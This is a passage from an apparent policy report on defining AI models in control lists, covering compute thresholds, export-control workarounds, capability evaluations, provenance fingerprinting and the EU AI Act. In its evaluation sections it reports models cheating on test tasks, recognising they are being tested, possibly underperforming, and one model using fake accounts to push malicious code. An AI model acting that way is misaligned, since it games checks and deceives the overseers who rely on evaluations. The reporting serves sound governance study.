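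Customers recognise AI models by product version. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Its four "thinking levels" let customers choose how much computing it uses on an answer, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) reports that a version for cybersecurity work has more restricted access. An entry reading "Gemini 4 Neon" would leave it unclear whether the cybersecurity version was included. A company can also update a model's weights without renaming the product.

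Drafters could add "and its derivative models", much as drug treaties add "and its salts". A derivative model is one made from another by further training, merging, compression or imitation of its outputs. But a salt yields the same parent chemical, whereas one derivative of a model may be a harmless translation tool and another may have lost its safety training. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also have a great many derivatives. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 from its Qwen models.

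The widest listing would cover the whole system, meaning the model together with its instructions and tools. A model that can run code and browse the web can do harm that it could not do by writing text alone. But the tools are mostly ordinary software, and the user can change them in minutes.

What a rule should cover depends on the duty it imposes. A rule against theft or export should cover the weights, because anyone who has them can rebuild the rest of the system. A rule on safe operation should cover the system, because the system is what acts in the world.

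### Why a name is precise but short-lived

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了*. The United Nations took about seven months to move two nitazenes from expert review to legal control, which was quick by its standards. In that time, Google alone would release about 17 more models if it kept up its pace. The pace may not last, and many new models might not need controls, but a list of named models would soon be out of date if each addition required a review and a vote.

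Derivatives make the problem worse because they take little computing to produce. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone can download a listed model, fine-tune it and publish the result under a new name.

Names work best for a small, known set of items. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships that its parties had to scrap. Battleships took years to build, and nobody could copy one quickly. A list of the largest existing AI models would also be short. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft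 treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Large developers also announce their products, so the law could require them to notify a regulator of each release. That would keep a named list reasonably complete for those companies, and each would know exactly which of its products the duties covered.

### Training compute as the nearest thing to a structural definition

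Most proposals for a class entry use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For the usual kind of language model, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

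6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, just as a chemist can check a formula before making the molecule. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by capability, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Large training runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

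Their draft treaty sets three thresholds.

| Activity | Compute | Treatment |
|---|---:|---|
| Any training | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Any training | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Any training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The last row covers derivatives. Many large open-weight models are already on people's computers, so the draft tries to stop only large modifications to them, not their use. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 with 1 per cent of its original training compute would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which the treaty would allow but inspectors would monitor. The draft also counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so a developer cannot get below a threshold by switching to less precise arithmetic.

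### What loosens the link between compute and hazard

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a compute threshold set today would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The table starts from a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP and uses their figures for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site.

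| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

By the fifth year, reaching a banned level of capability would require no approval. To address this, the draft restricts research on better training methods and lets officials lower the thresholds. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, since it still covers older, inefficient models after smaller ones have overtaken them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

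Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, weakens the link further. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that it separates what a model can do from the original training run. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6 per cent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumed figure), one pass through them would take

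6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Even ten passes would stay below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. The smaller model's earlier training had used far more compute, so the result depends on whether the law counts the compute from one run or from all of the model's training.

A third difficulty is computing spent at run time, after training has finished. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 10 per cent of attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

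1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Using more compute when a model is run can make it far more useful without changing its weights or training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could raise models below a threshold to the level of those above it. It also notes that many of the techniques stop improving results at some point, however much compute is added. This limits the problem, at least for tasks the model never gets right or whose answers the user cannot check.

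*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the current threshold regimes, including the EU AI Act, and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to run-time compute. Rules could also count run-time compute, but *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains why it is hard to define. Several parties can share the work, and one agent may store a result that another uses later, so it is unclear where a single run begins and ends. Agents that keep learning also blur the boundary between running and training.

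*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a better solution. The law could cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also those above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, whose developers trained them to benefit from extra computing at run time. This resembles the two-part definition of chlorinated paraffins in the Stockholm Convention. Such a rule would miss fewer hazardous models but cover many more ordinary ones, since dozens of models had already passed 10²⁴ by 2025.

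*Beyond Training* concludes that a compute threshold is still useful as a pre-screen for picking out models that deserve a closer look. The evidence supports little more than this. A loose link between compute and hazard is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads only to a report or a test, but a ban based on compute alone needs a much closer link or very frequent revision.

### Chips designed to fall below the limit

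A manufacturer can redesign a product to fall below a technical threshold. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that exceeded a limit on processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 transferred data at exactly 600. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which transferred data at 400 and was otherwise almost the same, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported.

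This was legal. Nvidia made a similarly modified version of its newer H100, called the H800, and shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. A year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* acknowledged that chips outside the limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The threshold failed because a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, and Nvidia could change one without losing much of what its customers wanted.

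The new rule dropped the data-exchange condition, kept the performance limit of 4,800 on a scale called total processing performance, and added controls on weaker chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, simply lowering the limit to 1,600 would have caught gaming chips and discontinued products that officials did not want to control. BIS therefore added a measure of density, which is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and said it would "preempt future workarounds". A data-centre chip with a performance of 1,600 or more now needed a full licence for China if its density was at least 5.92, and a lighter tier of control applied below that.

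It made workarounds more expensive. Take a data-centre chip with a performance of 4,000. To escape even the lighter tier, its density would have to be below 1.6, so its area would have to exceed

4,000/1.6 = 2,500 mm²,

about three times the largest single piece of silicon that chipmakers can print. But a designer could still reduce performance. Nvidia's H20 had a performance of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which that part of the lighter tier began, and a density of about 2.9, also just under the relevant limit. Its fast memory made it good at running models, which the rule did not measure. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China as well.

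The current policy adds a limit on memory bandwidth. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply for case-by-case review if a chip's performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gives the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples of such chips. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment.

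The numerical wording of the 2022 rule gave Nvidia a design target. Exporters complained that another part of the rule, a catch-all for any other controlled item that matched the chips' performance, was hard to apply, and BIS replaced it with references to nine specific categories.

Both problems would probably arise with training compute. A threshold works best when it measures something that a developer can reduce only by making the product less capable. Chip performance meets this condition fairly well. Training compute meets it less well, because developers can use distillation and better methods to reduce compute without losing as much capability.

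### Capability categories

A capability category groups models by what they can do, regardless of how developers made them. It is the AI equivalent of an effect-based definition. Several companies already use such categories in voluntary safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known threat. This help is measured against the tools available in 2021, which keeps the standard from loosening as other AI models improve. For cyberattacks, the "High" level includes a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and also during development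 for a model at the more dangerous "Critical" level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has a category for AI that speeds up AI research. One of its levels covers a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

The best argument for listing AI models by capability is that coverage depends on the hazard a model poses. A distilled model that can help a novice make a pathogen is covered however little compute went into it, and remains covered if it is renamed. Evasion is also hard, because a developer selling a model that writes excellent code cannot easily remove the skill that makes it useful for cyberattacks. Drug makers face the same difficulty under a ban based on a drug's effects.

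The main drawback of listing by capability is uncertainty. Words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" leave room for disagreement, and somebody has to test each model to see whether it qualifies. A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model may not know whether its product is covered. Capability categories also tend to be over-inclusive, unlike drug definitions, because a drug usually has a few important effects while a general-purpose model has thousands of abilities, most of them useful. If every leading model can give advanced help with biology, a category based on that ability will cover all of them, including those that medical researchers rely on. The duty attached to the category should then be something like monitoring or limits on particular uses, since a ban would remove the useful abilities along with the dangerous one.

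### What treaty and red-line proposals list

Proposals for international agreements mostly rely on compute. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals. Four set specific compute thresholds, and four left the thresholds open. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of hardware controls that would prevent training beyond a set amount of compute.

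The draft from Scher and colleagues also has a capability category. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits it sets without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This makes it a hybrid listing, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

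It also limits training runs above the monitoring threshold to a whitelist of approved techniques. New techniques are therefore forbidden until officials approve them, unlike new drugs, which are usually legal until officials list them. A whitelist avoids under-inclusion but also blocks harmless inventions. Supporters of the proposal accept this because they consider the hazard so extreme, but people who think the danger is smaller or more distant will find it too restrictive.

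A low threshold is also hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is more than 600 times lower. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing this limit would be challenging and would rely on sales records, inspections and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as algorithms improve and thresholds fall.

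The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a different kind of proposal that urges governments to agree on things AI must never do. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025. The Call does not commit its signatories to a particular list, but the encyclopedia entry *Global call for AI red lines* gives the Call's suggested red lines as lethal autonomous weapons, AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. The Call asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, and governments have not reached one.

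These examples include both things a system does and uses people make of it. A regulator would need to examine a system to determine whether it copies itself. A ban on AI in nuclear command restricts a use and needs no list of models, just as the ban on chemical weapons covers chlorine, which is not on its lists. Bans on uses are the easiest to write broadly because they leave every other use of the same model lawful, but they do little against a model that causes harm without anyone intending it.

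The World Economic Forum (2025) adds that a red line on behaviour should be demanding enough to require rigorous testing and monitoring of the whole system, not just a simple filter on a model's outputs. That seems right, since users can often get round a filter by rewording a request.

### Where the chemical analogy breaks down

Lists of AI models and lists of chemicals both use a measurable feature as a proxy for hazard, and the proxy is sometimes wrong. A large training run can produce a fairly harmless model, and naloxone is structurally similar to the opioids it counteracts. Indicative lists and exemptions could help in both fields.

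A chemist can work out a compound's structure from a sample, but an inspector who has a model's weights can only count the parameters, not tell how much compute was used in training. For that the inspector has to rely on records, as when establishing which country a giraffe bone came from. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that companies do not always disclose or even track the exact figure. No one can yet determine all of a model's abilities from its weights, either.

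A model's abilities can change after a regulator has classified it, through a better prompt, a new tool or a few hours of fine-tuning, whereas sarin remains the same chemical whoever holds it. An entry based on capability would therefore have to specify the conditions under which it applies, including which tools the model has and how much run-time computing it can use. Developers would also need to know which later changes require a new decision.

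Another difference is that a small stock of a chemical limits the harm it can do, so the Chemical Weapons Convention can relax its checks for small research stocks. A similar exemption for model weights would not work, because a single copy can become a million at almost no cost. The nearest equivalent to a limit on quantity is a limit on the chips available to run the model. That would slow down someone who needs many copies at once to misuse it, but would do little to stop someone who needs a single good answer.

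## Testing whether an AI model falls within a capability category

Nobody can yet read a model's abilities from its weights, so testers have to give it tasks and count how many it completes. This capability evaluation is how they determine whether the model falls within a capability category, and the result depends on the tasks and the testers as well as on the model.

Companies already act on such results. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after the model exceeded the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in internal evaluations.

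### From a definition to a score

Testers first turn the category's definition into tasks. To test for OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks, for example, they build practice networks, because they cannot let a model attack a real bank, and they decide which targets count as reasonably well defended. Two teams could build different networks from the same definition, and a model might qualify on one but not the other. A law that uses a capability category should therefore specify the test or name a body that will.

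The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They write clear instructions and give the model tools, time and perhaps several attempts. They also need a harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its actions. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, because a model that fails a task under one set of conditions may complete it under another.

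Scoring is simple when a task has one right answer, but testers also have to check how the model reached it. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes using an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which detected many cases of cheating. Counting those tasks as failures stops cheating from raising the score, but the testers still don't know whether the model could have done the tasks without cheating.

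### Forty-five passes out of 100

Suppose a category covers any model that can complete at least half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a model passes 45 of the 100 tasks in the test. Those 100 are a sample of the tasks that the testers could have set, and a different 100 would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error of the pass rate is

√(0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.050.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 9.8 percentage points, so it runs from about 35 to 55 per cent. The 50 per cent threshold is inside the interval, so the test does not show whether the model belongs to the category. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 50 per cent would score 45 or lower about 18 per cent of the time.

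| Passes out of 100 | 95% confidence interval | Position against a 50% threshold |
|---:|---:|---|
| 40 | 30.4% to 49.6% | Below |
| 45 | 35.2% to 54.8% | Undecided |
| 55 | 45.2% to 64.8% | Undecided |
| 60 | 50.4% to 69.6% | Above |

A score from 41 to 59 is too close to the threshold to show whether the model meets it. Adding tasks narrows the interval, but slowly. If the model passed 180 of 400 tasks, the same 45 per cent rate, the interval would run from 40.1 to 49.9 per cent and only just exclude the threshold.

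The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, but test designers often write several similar ones. If the 100 tasks came in 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, they would provide only as much information as about 33 independent tasks. The interval would then run from 28 to 62 per cent.

Real tests can be smaller than this. Tier 4, the top level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had 48 problems when Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of them. The model solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Even this 30-point gap was not statistically significant.

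When a model's test result is inconclusive, the regulator should consider which mistake would do more harm, wrongly including the model or wrongly leaving it out. If membership only requires a developer to file a report, the regulator can reasonably include every model whose interval reaches the threshold, including the one with 45 passes. If membership means a ban, the regulator might require the whole interval to be above the threshold, which takes 60 passes. The regulator can also order a longer test, or set a lower threshold that triggers closer study before a model reaches the main one.

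### Errors outside the confidence interval

The interval reflects only chance in which tasks were included in the test. Elicitation can change a score much more. According to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's standard interface and 99.9 per cent with a different harness. If the threshold were 80 per cent, whether the model fell within the category would depend on the harness.

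A model's test result also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems (13 per cent) in each of two runs, but eight different problems (17 per cent) across both. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try repeatedly, so a test that allows one attempt may understate the hazard.

Tests can also overstate ability. If the answers were in a model's training data, the model may be recalling them instead of working them out. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34 per cent of the tasks in HCAST, a collection that METR uses for its best-known benchmark, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those tasks the benchmark includes. In cybersecurity, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities.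 The second benchmark may be harder, so the 61-point drop may not be due to memorisation alone. The second benchmark is still the more relevant test for a category about attacks on new software.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for examining a model's internal workings review transcripts of its behavioural audits. The investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Evaluators cannot correct a score for the effect of this awareness without such an estimate.

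Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute agreed that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either improved training or awareness of the test could explain the better behavior.

Both cases concern how models choose to behave, which awareness of being tested can affect directly. A capability category depends on what a model can do, so the narrower worry is that a model might do less than its best on a test. METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this and concluded that it was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The checklist relies on the developer's word, so it is a weaker safeguard for a regulator who has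 reason to doubt the developer.

### Scores that cross a line within a year

A benchmark saturates when models solve nearly all of it. GPT-5 Pro scored 13 per cent on Tier 4 in 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent in early 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 98 per cent on a revised version of the problem set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A saturated test can still show that a model is above an old threshold, but it can't support a higher threshold or rank the models that pass. Testers then need harder tasks, and scores on those are not comparable with the old ones.

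Anthropic has faced this difficulty when judging how far its models can automate AI research. Its best task-based tests have saturated, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds noticeably less conviction in the company's "low" rating as a result.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose almost as sharply. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025, reported a best score of 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 reported 41.3 per cent for that model and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A category with a threshold of 20 per cent would have been empty at the start and had at least three members 13 months later.

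About half of that rise came with one model, and earlier scores would have given little warning of the jump. Testing once a year would be too infrequent. A regulator could require a test before each major release and, for the most dangerous categories, also during training. The regulator should also plan for the number of models in a category to grow quickly, because a licensing system that can handle three models may not cope with fifty.

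### How far outsiders can check a developer's conclusion

Developers run most of these tests themselves and often set the thresholds too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. METR, an outside organization, has reviewed several of Anthropic's conclusions, with access that varied between reviews.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment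 training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Their agreement therefore depends largely on a judgment about capability, so it would lose its main basis once a model became capable enough, even if nothing else about the model changed.

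METR's earlier work shows that an outsider can agree with a conclusion but reject the case made for it. In May, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it relied on later evidence, including its own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had cited an internal survey about the model's use, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

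Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes METR's improved access, which came too late for the October review. For its November review, METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Better access did not resolve this dispute about a case near the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret it.

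Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check the reasons for them. Giving one trusted evaluator access is clearly better than giving no one access, but a court or a rival government would need more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to speak of verifying companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Her objection is strongest for claims about how a model will behave. It is weaker for a pass rate on a fixed set of tasks, which an outsider can reproduce with the model and the harness.

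### Whether an unnamed model derives from a named one

A list that names a model "and its derivative models" needs a different membership test, because the regulator has to find out whether a model published under a new name came from the listed one. Researchers call this provenance testing, and they call the features they compare a fingerprint.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a method for testing whether a suspect model is derived from a listed one, using only prompts and the models' responses. The method gives both models the same short random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation, and records how often they produce the same next token. It then compares the suspect with several unrelated control models in the same way. The suspect counts as a derivative only if its next tokens match the listed model's significantly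 more often than they match any control's.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the suspect model might agree with the listed model on 62 per cent and with the closest control on 40 per cent. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap. If the figures were 42 and 40 per cent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 per cent of the method's positive findings were correct (precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivatives (recall). The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the test assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin. The method can miss a derivative that has had extensive further training, and it can wrongly link two independent models trained on similar data, such as two medical systems.

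*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how serious that second error could be. It compared the tokens to which 32 open-weight models assigned the highest probability after 250 fixed prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with no documented relationship had an average similarity of 0.22, and models fine-tuned from a known base averaged 0.39 with that base. But models that shared training data but no weights scored 0.48, so a high score does not prove that one model came from another.

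Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base of five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The correct base was among the top two candidates every time but ranked first only once. The fingerprint usually matched a model to the right family but did not reliably identify its base. Each model also derives from both the base that supplied its weights and R1, which supplied its training examples, and the study looked only for the base. If a law named R1 and covered imitation of its outputs, identifying a model's base would not show whether the law applied to it.

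Other methods have narrower results:

- Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested about 700 variants of five base models and report high detection rates with almost no false positives. The variants had undergone further training or compression.
- *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used patterns in how models refuse requests, and tested 76 derivatives of seven base models. Distillation and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, both made the fingerprint much weaker.
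- *SELF* (2025) compares the weights themselves. It recognised fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 that an earlier weight-based method had missed, but a regulator can use it only with access to the weights.

A test's reported precision can mislead a regulator who searches a whole market, where derivatives may be much rarer than in the benchmark. In the larger of the benchmarks that Nikolić and colleagues used, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 models on the market derive from a listed one, and that a test detects 85 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 85 derivatives and 198 unrelated models, so only 30 per cent of the models it flagged would be derivatives. A positive result would justify asking the developer for training records or inspecting the weights, but not imposing a penalty.

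## AI laws that combine general criteria with named designations

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines several ways of writing a control list. It defines the most capable AI models by their capabilities, uses a compute threshold as a proxy for that category, and lets officials add individual models. For other AI systems, it lists uses. American state laws rely mainly on a compute threshold, while several bills in Congress would give officials more discretion.

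### How a model enters the EU's systemic-risk class

Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The most capable models present "systemic risk", meaning that they could have an impact across the EU through their reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the market, must therefore also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

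A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this standard rises as better models are released, a model that qualified in 2023 may no longer qualify in 2026, even if it hasn't changed. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological weapons avoids this problem. A moving standard keeps the class small, which helps an office with limited staff, but a model that can help a novice make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a better model is released.

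The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, because providers need to know whether a model qualifies before they can test it. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the figure before a large training run begins, so a provider can give notice before the model exists.

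The compute presumption has become more important than the capability criterion it is meant to indicate. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, however little compute was used to train it. In its published answers to companies, though, the Commission does not expect providers below 10²⁵ FLOP to notify it or meet the extra duties unless it has designated their model. This gives small developers a clear answer, but a very capable model trained with little compute stays outside the class until the Commission designates it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold.

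The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act gives the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
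- its reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight its criteria, and its only number is the figure for business users. A model with few users and excellent benchmark results could qualify, and so could a weaker one that millions of people use. The Commission can amend the annex, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal document had moved rules on the designation criteria down the Commission's list of priorities. Designation, which is meant to catch models that the threshold misses, was therefore still the least developed part of the system six months before enforcement began.

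The compute threshold may change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review", and the Commission can adjust it without new legislation. Raising it would exclude older models that nobody now considers advanced, but would also leave more of the newer, efficiently trained models to individual designation.

### Two ways out

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risk. It might show that a large training run went badly and produced a model much less capable than the leading ones. Safety measures generally do not count, because the Commission reasons that they reduce the risk a model presents but do not change what kind of model it is. This is sensible, since someone with a copy of the weights may be able to remove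 the safety measures.

The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument, and they end only if it agrees. Providers therefore can't delay the duties by submitting a weak argument. But a provider with a good argument must still carry out evaluations that may turn out not to have been required.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually can request a reassessment to have the designation removed. It must wait at least six months after the decision and give detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A large company that releases models as often as Google has recently might well have replaced the designated model before it could ask. The wait matters more for small companies with one product and for open-weight models, which stay in circulation after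 their developer has moved on to newer ones.

Even so, the provider has a dedicated route and a date, which the American fentanyl law does not offer for harmless substances.

### What counts as one model

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, count as one model, whatever names they are sold under. The Commission chose this rule because it could not find a good boundary between small updates and new models. The rule also means that companies do not have to file a new notification every few weeks.

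Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. A product released today could still qualify for that delay if it descends from an old enough training run. The Commission concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether it does.

When another company modifies a model, it becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line is

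⅓ × 2 × 10²⁵ ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is about twice what it took to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning uses so little compute that nearly all derivative models fall far below the line. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet it now and calls the test forward-looking.

The one-third compute threshold is a reasonable guide to whether a modified model is more capable, but not to whether it is more dangerous, because removing a model's safety training takes very little compute. The underlying test mentions systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat a harmful modification below the threshold as significant, which a company relying on the threshold alone would not expect.

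The modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original model took. In that case, the guidelines substitute one of two fixed figures, depending on whether the original is a systemic-risk model.

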